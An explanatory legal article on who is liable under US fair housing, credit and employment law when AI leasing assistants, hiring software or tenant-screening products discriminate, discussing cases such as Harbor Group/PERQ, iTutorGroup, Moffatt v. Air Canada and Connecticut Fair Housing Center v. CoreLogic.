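# Who is legally responsible when an AI agent discriminates in housing, credit or hiring

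## The parties, the laws and the two kinds of discrimination claim

United States law bars landlords, lenders and employers from refusing people or giving them worse terms because of race, sex, disability and certain other traits. Congress passed the main statutes between 1964 and 1990, when a person usually made these decisions and worked for the business legally responsible for them. Software now writes the advertisement, picks who sees it, scores the applicant and sometimes sends the refusal, and a different company may handle each step. Someone who suspects discrimination therefore has to work out which company broke the law, and sometimes whether any did.

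In an invented case, a property manager with several hundred apartments buys a leasing assistant from a software vendor. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning software built on an AI model that takes actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. It answers enquiries, books viewings, collects documents, and accepts or declines applications. The vendor rents the underlying general-purpose model from a developer. The property manager also pays an online platform to show its ads and a screening company to score applicants from credit and court records. A Black woman applies for a one-bedroom apartment. She holds a housing voucher, a federal subsidy that would pay most of her rent straight to the landlord. The score reflects her old debts but not the voucher. The AI agent reads the score and sends her a refusal, and no employee of the property manager opens her file.

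She could sue any of five companies.

| Company | Part it plays | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Property manager | Deployer (uses the product on its own applicants) and user (gives it instructions) | Rental criteria, the cut-off score, whether a person reviews refusals |
| Leasing-assistant company | Vendor | The AI agent's built-in instructions, its default settings, whether it can refuse anyone unaided |
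| Model company | Developer | The model's training and general behavior, the terms on which others may use it |
| Online platform | Carries the ads | Ad delivery: which people in the chosen audience actually see an ad |
| Screening company | Vendor | Which records feed the score and how much each one weighs |

No single party controlled the whole refusal. The property manager set the cut-off, the screening company built the score, and the developer may not know that anyone uses its model to rent out apartments.

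### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. A leasing clerk, for example, is the legal agent of the landlord who employs her. An AI agent is a product, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law that American courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, which cannot be anyone's legal agent.

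So the leasing assistant is not the property manager's legal agent, even if it behaves like a clerk. But the vendor is a company, and it may be the property manager's legal agent if it runs the assistant on the manager's behalf and under the manager's control. That would have legal consequences for both the vendor and the manager.

### Whom the statutes bind

The law forbids discrimination on listed grounds in tenancies, loans and employment. The grounds and the parties who must comply vary by statute.

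The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, lists the protected traits as race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (in practice, having children) and national origin. The list omits source of income, so the Act does not forbid landlords to refuse tenants simply because they use vouchers, though a number of states and cities do. The Act's central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, lists forbidden acts without specifying who must commit them. It is unlawful to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of a protected trait, or to publish, or cause someone else to publish, a housing advertisement that indicates a preference based on such a trait. A neighboring section applies only to those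 whose business includes making or buying home loans, or selling, brokering or appraising homes.

The *Fair Housing Act* (1968) lists prohibited acts without naming who commits them. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that the Act excludes no class of defendant. The court accepted that a company that neither sells nor rents homes can be liable, provided the plaintiff proves proximate cause, a close enough connection between the company's own conduct and the harm. A defendant must still be a person in the legal sense. The Act defines "person" to include corporations, partnerships, associations and trustees, but does not list software.

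The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all kinds of credit, including mortgages, credit cards and business loans. It binds "creditors", meaning those who regularly extend or renew credit, those who regularly arrange it for others, and those who take over a loan after joining in the decision to grant it. It prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Unlike the Fair Housing Act, it also protects people whose income comes from public assistance, which could matter a good deal to a voucher holder who wanted a loan. An ordinary lease is probably not credit, so the Act would have little bearing on her dispute over the apartment.

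Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It applies to employment agencies, unions, training programs and employers with at least fifteen employees. It defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and much of the argument over hiring software is about that phrase.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over and applies to employers with at least twenty employees. Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects qualified people with disabilities and applies to employers with at least fifteen employees, the same threshold as Title VII. Both laws also cover employment agencies and unions, and both define "employer" to include its agents. The disability statute is more explicit about selection tools and outside suppliers. It forbids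 selection tests that screen out people with disabilities unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also forbids an employer to take part in a contract that has the effect of discriminating against its own applicants, so the employer is still bound by the statute when it buys the test from someone else.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It would be disparate treatment if the leasing assistant offered viewings to people with typically white names and told everyone else that the apartment was gone. The Fair Housing Act also separately forbids telling people, because of race, that an available home is unavailable. Proof can come from an instruction in the system's settings, or from a test in which someone sends the same enquiry twice and changes only the name. The plaintiff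 has to show that the trait was a reason for the treatment, but not that anyone was hostile. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down an employer's policy of keeping fertile women out of jobs with lead exposure, although the employer said it aimed to protect their future children. With software it is harder to say whose reason counts, since the property manager may not have wanted or noticed the pattern.

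Disparate impact concerns a neutral rule or tool that disproportionately harms a protected group and that the defendant cannot adequately justify. The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it concluded that Congress meant Title VII to address the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

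The Supreme Court did not settle whether the same idea applied to housing until *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). Texas distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing, and the Inclusive Communities Project, a Dallas nonprofit, complained that too many went to Black inner-city neighborhoods and too few to white suburbs. The Court ruled five to four that plaintiffs may bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. *Supreme Court Upholds Disparate Impact Under Fair Housing Act* (2015), by the law firm Orrick, traces the ruling to the words "otherwise make unavailable", which the majority read as referring to results, and notes that the Court extended the ruling to the section on home lending.

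The majority also said that a statistical gap alone is not enough. A plaintiff must meet a "robust causality requirement" by tying the gap to a particular policy of the defendant. Appeals courts disagree about how much this added. The Second Circuit does not treat the phrase as a new rule, while the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has read it as more demanding than HUD's test. The nonprofit lost in 2016, when the trial judge found it had not proved that a specific practice caused the disparity.

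### The three-step test

Courts sort disparate-impact claims with a test in which the burden of proof moves back and forth. HUD wrote the housing version into a regulation in 2013:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
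3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice, with a less discriminatory effect, could serve that interest.

In the voucher case, the property manager would argue at step two that the score predicts unpaid rent. The applicant would reply at step three that a score that counted the voucher, or measured only the share of rent she pays herself, would predict unpaid rent just as well and screen out fewer Black applicants.

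Under the employment version, the test is whether the practice is "job related" and consistent with business necessity, and then whether the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative. This test has been part of Title VII since 1991, so no agency can repeal it. The housing version has less protection. In January the department proposed deleting the regulation and leaving the question to the courts, and an August notice from HUD (2026) shows that the proposal was still pending.

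To defeat a disparate-impact claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring such claims under the Act. *Inclusive Communities* did not decide whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims.

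### What the numbers can and cannot prove

Suppose that over a year 200 white and 200 Black people apply to the property manager. It approves 120 of the white applicants (60%) and 84 of the Black applicants (42%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 42/60, or 0.70.

In the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, four federal agencies agreed to generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.70 would fall below that threshold. HUD's regulation contains no such threshold, so a housing plaintiff can cite the four-fifths ratio only by analogy.

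Even in employment, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention, and a ratio below four-fifths does not show that the gap is more than luck. If an employer hires 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, but chance alone would often produce that. The property manager's figures are much stronger evidence. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap of at least 18 points among 400 people would turn up about three times in ten thousand. The gap is roughly 3.6 standard deviations, and the Supreme Court suggested in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury-selection case, that more than two or three should make a court suspicious.

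A ratio above 0.80 is not a safe harbor either. A landlord that approves 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.92 but refuses Black applicants five times as often. The ratio also covers only people who applied. If the platform showed the ads mainly to white users, the 400 do not include the people who never saw them.

When a chain of companies is involved, a larger problem is that the 0.70 ratio describes the whole process. Suppose the screening score passes 160 of the white applicants and 120 of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The AI agent then approves 120 of those 160 and 84 of those 120, which is 75% against 70%, a ratio of 0.93. Nearly all of the disparity came from the score, and the AI agent's contribution is small enough to be chance. Other figures for the two stages could give the same 0.70 with most of the disparity coming from the AI agent.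 Step one of the test requires the plaintiff to identify the practice that caused the harm, so she needs the figures for each stage, which the companies have and she does not. Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory stage by pointing to balanced final results.

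Failing the four-fifths rule does not make a practice illegal, because the defendant may still justify it. The rule's future is also in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, called the Guidelines unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent a rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review. Neither step changes Title VII or the claims that private plaintiffs can bring under it.

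### Four routes to a defendant

The most direct way to hold a company liable is for its own conduct. The Fair Housing Act prohibits certain acts without specifying who must commit them, so a plaintiff can in principle sue any of the five companies under it. The proximate cause requirement is the main reason some of them would avoid liability.

A company may also be liable because it acted as a legal agent. If the statute binds an employer and "any agent" of an employer, a vendor that takes over part of the hiring may be bound as if it were the employer.

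Vicarious liability makes a principal responsible for its legal agent's wrongs. If the leasing vendor is the property manager's legal agent and discriminates in the course of that work, the property manager is liable even if it did not know about the discrimination.

Last, the company may fill a role named in a statute. A business that regularly arranges loans is a creditor even if it never lends money, and one that regularly finds workers for employers is an employment agency whatever it calls itself.

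None of these statutes names the developer of an AI model. To hold a developer liable, the applicant would have to show that its own conduct made the apartment unavailable to her or that it was somebody's legal agent. Neither description easily fits a company that sells the same model to thousands of customers for thousands of purposes.

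## Liability of the landlord, lender or employer that uses the AI

Of the five companies in the voucher case, the property manager is the easiest to sue. It had an apartment to rent and refused the applicant. It has its own duty not to discriminate, as employers do under Title VII and lenders do under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and buying software does not transfer that duty to the seller. Because agency law treats a computer program as an instrument, a refusal that the AI agent sends is the manager's own refusal.

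The deployer is also legally responsible for discrimination by people and companies that act on its behalf. For example, it can be liable if an engineer at the vendor wrote the instruction to turn voucher holders away.

### Liability without fault

The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). The dispute began in the California town of Twenty-Nine Palms, where Emma Holley and her husband David wanted to buy a house. They were an interracial couple. They alleged that Grove Crank, a salesman for the real estate company Triad, blocked the sale because of race. They sued Crank and Triad, and later David Meyer, Triad's president and sole shareholder. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that Meyer could be personally liable simply because he had the right to control Crank.

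The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Act does not mention vicarious liability, and the Court reasoned that when Congress creates what is in effect a tort claim, it intends ordinary tort rules to apply. Under those rules, a company is liable for the wrongs of its employees and legal agents, but its officers and owners normally are not. So if a leasing clerk turned away Black applicants against written orders, the property management company would be liable, but its chief executive would not.

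The Court also held that a right to control someone's work does not by itself make that person a legal agent. Both sides must also have agreed that one will act on the other's behalf. A leasing vendor will often meet this consent requirement, because the manager pays it to answer enquiries on the manager's behalf. It would be harder to settle how much control the manager had.

In 2016, HUD turned these principles into a regulation, section 100.7 of its *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989), which sets out four ways a landlord can be liable.

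| Ground | Does it matter what the landlord knew? |
|---|---|
| Its own conduct | The regulation sets no knowledge requirement |
| Failing to stop discrimination by an employee or legal agent | Yes. It must have known, or should have known, and not acted promptly |
| Failing to stop discrimination by a third party | Yes, as above, and it must also have had the power to stop it |
| Vicarious liability for an employee or legal agent | No |

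Landlords asked HUD for a safe harbor if they trained their staff, required their management companies to do the same and ran a complaints hotline. HUD refused, saying that training might help a landlord avoid violations but would not excuse them. By the same logic, a landlord that audited its leasing assistant every month would still be liable if the vendor, acting as the landlord's legal agent, discriminated through the assistant.

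Section 100.7 is still in force, and HUD's January proposal to delete the agency's disparate-impact test would not change it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. This hardly affects the vicarious-liability ground, because *Meyer* supports it independently.

The third-party ground is weaker. The rule's text covers any discriminatory housing practice, but in 2016 HUD explained it as a rule about harassment, typically of one tenant by another. In *Francis v. Kings Park Manor* (2021), the full Second Circuit rejected a claim over harassment by another tenant, partly because landlords ordinarily have little control over their tenants' behavior. A landlord has far more control over a chatbot on its own website, which it can usually reconfigure or switch off. But an applicant relying on this ground alone would be asking a court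 to extend it.

### When the vendor is an "independent contractor"

A software vendor can be a legal agent even if its contract describes it, as software contracts often do, as an independent contractor and not an agent. A real estate broker, for example, is commonly both an independent contractor and the seller's legal agent. HUD treats agency as a question of fact that depends on the agent's responsibilities, duties and functions. *Liability Under the Fair Housing Act* (2017), a consultant's review of the case law, found that most disputes depended on whether the supposed principal had actual authority to direct the work. Where that authority was weak or missing, some courts did not hold the principal liable, including some absentee owners of rental property.

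HUD's regulations also define "broker or agent" more broadly, to include anyone authorized to act for another person on any matter related to renting a home. Read literally, that covers a company whose chatbot answers rental enquiries, even if the landlord doesn't control the company. But section 100.7 makes vicarious liability depend on agency law, so a court would probably still consider whether the landlord had that control.

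The manager's argument that the vendor is not its legal agent is most plausible where the vendor simply licenses a product and the manager sets it up. If the argument succeeds, the manager is no longer liable for the vendor's wrongs, but it has also shown that it ran the system itself, which makes the refusals more clearly its own conduct.

The independent-contractor label could help the manager most if the vendor was truly independent and added a discriminatory rule without telling the manager. An applicant might then argue that a landlord's duty not to discriminate is nondelegable, so the landlord is liable whoever commits the breach. The Ninth Circuit relied on that idea in *Meyer*, but the Supreme Court found no support for it in the Fair Housing Act. The Court's holding concerned individual officers and owners, who it noted were not the contracting parties. A landlord that hires a vendor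 is a contracting party, so the question remains open, but the Court's reasoning does not favor the applicant. Her stronger argument is that the manager itself made the apartment unavailable to her, since the refusal went out in its name.

Many property managers work for a separate owner, and *Meyer* cites with apparent approval *Walker v. Crigler*, a 1992 decision that held an owner liable for its manager's discrimination. An owner may therefore also be liable for discriminatory refusals by its manager's AI leasing assistant, even if the owner has never heard of the assistant.

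### Harbor Group and PERQ

The invented voucher case resembles a real one. Harbor Group, an apartment management company, used a conversational leasing assistant from the software company PERQ on its websites. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, asked about an apartment at Northgate Crossing in Wheeling, Illinois. According to Open Communities (2024), the fair housing nonprofit she complained to, the assistant told her that the property would not accept her voucher.

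Open Communities investigated for more than six months and reported similar automated statements at over 100 Harbor properties. Its *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes the system as "preprogrammed", saying it detected that someone had a voucher and then issued a standard refusal. So the alleged policy was a fixed rule that Harbor did not take vouchers, and nobody claimed that the software had created it. *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (Carey, 2023) quotes the complaint as alleging that the defendants "intentionally employed" PERQ's system to communicate that policy.

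Richardson and Open Communities sued Harbor and PERQ in federal court in Chicago in September 2023. Illinois law forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, but the federal Fair Housing Act does not, so the federal claim had to be about race. The plaintiffs said that Black people make up 78% of housing voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. Since only about one in seven Illinois residents is Black, a Black resident would be roughly twenty times as likely as other residents to hold a voucher. A court would want to compare only people who might realistically rent from Harbor, but the gap would probably still be large.

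The law was a bigger problem for the plaintiffs than the statistics. In *Knapp v. Eagle Property Management* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind the Chicago court, had refused to allow a disparate-impact claim over a landlord's rejection of vouchers because Congress had made the voucher program voluntary for landlords. The plaintiffs could have argued that the later *Inclusive Communities* decision undermined *Knapp*, but they would have started at a disadvantage.

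The parties settled before any court reached that question. Judge Sara Ellis signed the consent decree on January 23, 2024, according to the docket in Law360's *Harbor Group International*, and kept the power to enforce it. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* sets out the terms:

- Harbor agreed not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income. For two years it would report its voucher applications and refusals in Illinois and seven other states to Open Communities.
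- PERQ agreed not to provide any client with a leasing assistant that violates the Fair Housing Act by automatically turning voucher holders away.
- Open Communities would help both companies write the assistant's answers about vouchers, and would provide fair housing training.
- The defendants admitted nothing, and the parties kept any payment confidential.

PERQ's promise covered more landlords because it applied to all of PERQ's clients. But it prohibited only refusals that violate the Fair Housing Act, and *Knapp* put in doubt whether refusing vouchers does. Harbor, the deployer, gave renters at its buildings a clearer commitment because its promise referred to source of income instead of the Act.

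### iTutorGroup

The best-known employment settlement involved three linked companies, trading as iTutorGroup, that hired thousands of people in the United States each year to teach English online to students in China. Their application form asked for a date of birth. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2022), the companies programmed their own software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants.

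An applicant exposed the rule by applying twice with different birth dates. HR Dive reports that the software rejected her immediately when she gave her real one. She applied again about a day later, changing only the date to make herself younger, and was offered an interview.

The EEOC sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. An explicit age limit is disparate treatment, so the agency did not need to prove a statistical disparity and avoided the dispute over whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Act. The companies could have tried to show that being younger was a genuine requirement of the job, but that would be hard to show for teaching English online.

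iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled in August 2023. The decree provided $365,000 for 200 rejected applicants, or about $1,800 each, and required training, a new anti-discrimination policy and limits on asking for birth dates. The company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the recruitment restrictions would matter mainly if it resumed. The case also raised the question of whether the tutors counted as employees, because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects employees. In its September 2023 announcement, the EEOC argued that fully remote workers do count when a company closely controls how they work.

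Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* treats the case as a first for AI. Another law firm, Seyfarth, points out that the complaint described only software that compared a birth date with a cut-off. Seyfarth is right, and this limits what we can learn from the case about AI agents. The case is good evidence that automating a discriminatory rule does not protect the employer that chose the rule, but it does not address a model that picks up a preference nobody gave it.

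### "The software decided"

Some deployers tell applicants that they cannot change a screening decision. Fortune (2024) reports that a housing voucher holder named Louis appealed the rejection of her rental application with references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening."

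A company that argues it could not override its software has a weak legal defence, because it has usually chosen that arrangement. A plaintiff can challenge its refusal to hear appeals as a practice with a disparate impact, and can challenge its choice of settings on the same ground. In the CoreLogic case, the property manager had selected which criminal records would count against applicants.

A Canadian tribunal rejected the same excuse in a case that did not involve discrimination. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and it refused the refund. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal interpreted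 this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind American courts. It also concerned negligent misrepresentation, so the airline was liable because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. A landlord's vicarious liability under *Meyer* is stricter, since reasonable care is no defence.

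There is little American legal authority on conversational systems. Harbor Group ended in a settlement, and the 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest Operations concerned an underwriting model. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), a law firm's advice to housing providers, predicts that regulators will see chatbot vendors as extensions of the leasing office, but it cites no decision about a leasing chatbot. The prediction fits the older cases well. Connecticut has gone further and barred the AI defence by statute.

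### "We did not know"

Not knowing that the AI discriminated is no defense to vicarious liability or to a disparate-impact claim, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. It helps more against a disparate-treatment claim, because the law is unsettled on whether a pattern in the model that nobody intended or noticed counts as the manager's own reason. An applicant would therefore be wise to plead disparate impact as well.

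Knowledge also matters when a landlord is accused of failing to correct someone else's discrimination. HUD says that a landlord "should have known" if it had information from which a reasonable person would conclude that the conduct was happening. This standard doesn't require the landlord to search for discrimination, so a manager might argue that it had no such information because it hadn't read the chat transcripts on the vendor's server. That argument is harder to make after the first complaint, and Spencer Fane notes that testers can now question a chatbot repeatedly and keep a verbatim record. Even if the argument succeeded, the manager could still be liable for its own conduct or its legal agent's.

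Credit law has a narrow defence of ignorance. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor is not liable for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved in the loan. This can protect a bank that buys loans from a discriminatory lender, but it does not protect a lender whose own software turned the borrower down.

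## When a tenant-screening company is liable for a refused tenancy

Landlords often blame a refusal on the screening company, and screening companies often respond that the landlord made the decision. The Second Circuit ruled on that argument on February 20, 2026, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, which had gone through a full trial. CoreLogic won because of how its product divided the work between the company and the landlord, so a product that divides it differently could lead to a different result.

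### How CrimSAFE flagged Mikhail Arroyo

Carmen Arroyo rented a one-bedroom apartment in Windham, Connecticut, in a building managed by WinnResidential. In 2015 an accident left her son Mikhail unable to walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave a nursing home, and she asked to move with him into a two-bedroom apartment in the same building. The on-site manager typed his details into CrimSAFE, a criminal-records product that WinnResidential bought from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

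CrimSAFE searches a database of more than half a billion criminal records and filters the results. CoreLogic sorts offenses into 36 categories and divides each one into felony convictions, felony charges, other convictions and other charges. For each of the 144 combinations, the landlord sets a "lookback period", the number of years for which that kind of record counts. It can be zero to 99 years for a conviction and zero to seven for a charge. According to the US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023), CoreLogic's unfiltered product found records for 14% of a pool of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported records for 6% of them.

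Mikhail's report read "Record(s) Found", with an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and then follow the building's own screening policies. The on-site manager could not verify this because WinnResidential had hidden the underlying records from building staff. Its executives worried that leasing commissions would sway the staff's decisions. The manager told Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number.

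Arroyo did not learn until December 2016 that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was withdrawn in April 2017. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, fourteen months after it had refused him and ten days after a hearing before Connecticut's civil rights commission. The company settled Arroyo's complaint by paying $50,000 and promising to train its staff.

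Three weeks before the refusal, HUD had advised landlords that they could not justify excluding people over arrests that did not lead to a conviction. CoreLogic emailed the guidance to its customers, including WinnResidential, and told them that each was responsible for its own criteria. A WinnResidential vice president replied that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers. Ten days later the on-site manager ran Mikhail's report.

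### The trial and the appeal

Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit, sued CoreLogic in 2018. They argued that CrimSAFE disproportionately shut out Black and Hispanic applicants and that CoreLogic had therefore made housing unavailable to them. After a ten-day trial without a jury, the district court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims. It decided that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because landlords disqualified applicants and CrimSAFE only matched them with records. The court therefore never decided whether the practice had a disparate impact.

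Some of the evidence had favored Arroyo. In a 2015 sales proposal, CoreLogic promised landlords that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". On the settings page, landlords chose how many years to "decline" applicants for each type of crime. When landlords asked for advice on these lookback periods, CoreLogic's account managers told them what other customers had chosen.

The District of Connecticut court gave this evidence little weight because the account managers had also said that the choice was the landlord's, and because it thought much of the "decline" wording was old and inconsistent with newer material. The argument about age is not entirely convincing, since CoreLogic wrote the 2015 proposal only eight months before WinnResidential refused Mikhail.

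On appeal, the US Department of Justice sided with the tenants in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* and urged the Second Circuit to set the judgment aside and send the case back.

The Second Circuit agreed with Arroyo that the trial court should not have started by asking whether the Act covered CoreLogic, because the Act excludes no class of defendant. Courts have applied it to insurers, lenders, real estate agents and local governments. The Act also has no general exemption for refusals based on criminal records. In 1988 Congress specifically allowed landlords to refuse people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs, which would have been unnecessary if the Act never covered such refusals.

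Whether CoreLogic had made housing unavailable was therefore a question of causation, which belongs in step one of the disparate-impact test. The correction did not help Arroyo, who lost on causation, but it may help other tenants. In the Second Circuit, a screening company can no longer end a case just by saying it is not a landlord. It has to argue about what it and its product did, and a plaintiff whose complaint is detailed enough will get to see the company's documents first.

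### The first-step rule

The court took its test for proximate cause from *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017). Miami alleged that banks had made predatory loans to Black and Latino residents, which led to foreclosures, lower property values and less tax revenue for the city. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act requires a direct relation between the violation and the injury, and that it is not enough for the injury to be foreseeable. It left the lower courts to work out what that meant for Miami.

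The Second Circuit reads this as a first-step rule: a defendant is liable for injuries that happen at the first step after its wrongful conduct, and not for injuries further along. CoreLogic's conduct was to supply CrimSAFE. What followed was a series of decisions that the landlord controlled:

1. how to configure CrimSAFE, including which records counted and for how long
2. which employees could see the full report
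3. what message would accompany a flagged record and appear in a refusal letter
4. whether to act on a report or investigate further, and whether to send the letter
5. whether to approve the application

Arroyo's lawyers argued in the *Arroyo Opening Brief* (2023) that an adverse report directly and foreseeably makes housing harder to get, and that the landlord's power to override it does not break the chain of causation. The court answered that many people's actions make housing harder to get, and that the Act does not provide a remedy for all of them.

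Arroyo also argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out old records and charges that had not led to a conviction. The court noted that federal law allows screening companies to report such charges for seven years. In the court's view, a company that merely fails to limit what landlords can see is too far removed from the refusal to be liable for it.

The first-step rule is less firm than the opinion suggests. In the *Miami* case, the Supreme Court called stopping at the first step a "general tendency" of the law and said that what falls within that step depends partly on the statute. Miami was also suing over losses it suffered only because the banks had harmed borrowers, whereas Mikhail was the person refused. On the other hand, the Court took the phrase "general tendency" from *Hemi Group v. City of New York* (2010), in which the city blamed an online cigarette seller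 for taxes that its customers had not paid. In that case, as in Arroyo's, somebody else's decision came between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

The standard of review also limits the ruling. The Second Circuit treats proximate cause as a finding of fact, which it overturns only if it is firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake. It would have to defer in the same way if a trial judge found that a landlord had simply done whatever the screening product recommended.

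### The cat's paw argument

Arroyo's last argument on causation borrowed a doctrine from employment law called "cat's paw", after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a vice president fired an employee, relying on accusations from supervisors who resented the employee's service in the Army Reserve. The vice president did not share their hostility, but the Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable because the vice president's own judgment did not automatically break the link between the supervisors' bias and the dismissal.

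On this argument, CoreLogic was like the supervisor and WinnResidential was like the vice president. The Second Circuit replied that the doctrine applies when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else's discrimination. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information, selected using WinnResidential's criteria, and told WinnResidential to apply its own policies. The court said that even if those policies were discriminatory, they "did not originate with CoreLogic".

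The on-site manager treated "Record(s) Found" as a refusal without using her own judgment, but that did not help Arroyo either. WinnResidential had hidden the record from her, and she had not followed the on-screen instruction to check it. The court attributed both facts to the landlord.

This part of the opinion may matter more to other vendors than the list of five decisions, because it implies that a landlord's final say will not always protect the company that supplied the recommendation. If a vendor builds a discriminatory criterion into its product and the landlord adopts the result without thinking, the vendor looks much more like the supervisors in *Staub*. The court rejected that comparison on the facts, so it did not need to decide whether the doctrine applied in *Staub*, which developed in cases about biased motives, also works in disparate-impact cases.

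### Who could sue, and the missing report

The Connecticut Fair Housing Center could not stay in the case because it lacked standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused. Since *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), fair housing groups had often met this requirement by showing that they had diverted staff and money to fight a discriminatory practice. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a challenge to the rules on an abortion drug, the Supreme Court said that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" in this way. In *Havens*, by contrast, the landlord's lies had directly interfered with the group's counseling service.

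The Second Circuit found that the Connecticut group did advocacy and public education, so its spending on CoreLogic was voluntary and didn't count as an injury. The group had tried to withdraw its claims five months after oral argument, but the court refused. The ruling could make vendors harder to sue, because applicants rarely know which product rejected them and nonprofits have often been the ones to find out. Groups that place tenants in housing should have an easier time suing, because a discriminatory screening product can interfere with that work.

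Arroyo had also sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which entitles people to see their own files if they properly identify themselves. For months CoreLogic told her she needed a power of attorney from her son, who was incapable of granting one. The trial court awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages. The Second Circuit reversed because the certificate she sent to prove she was his conservator lacked a visible court seal, even after CoreLogic told her the certificate needed one.

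### The SafeRent case

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions is now called SafeRent Solutions. In 2022 two Black women with housing vouchers, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued it in Massachusetts over a different product, the SafeRent Score. Louis is the applicant whose management company told her it could not override the result. Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, sets out the plaintiffs' allegations, which a judge has to accept as true when deciding a motion to dismiss.

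The score runs from 200 to 800 and is meant to predict how well an applicant will comply with a lease. SafeRent calculates it from credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions. The score does not count housing vouchers, although Louis's voucher paid about 69% of her rent. The landlord picks a minimum score, and SafeRent returns "accept", "decline" or a conditional result. The landlord cannot change the formula, and SafeRent does not disclose how much weight each factor gets.

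SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because it made no housing decisions. The US Department of Justice opposed that argument in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023), which HUD's lawyers also signed. The brief argued that a screening company can be directly liable under the Act for its own conduct, but took no position on whether SafeRent had broken the law.

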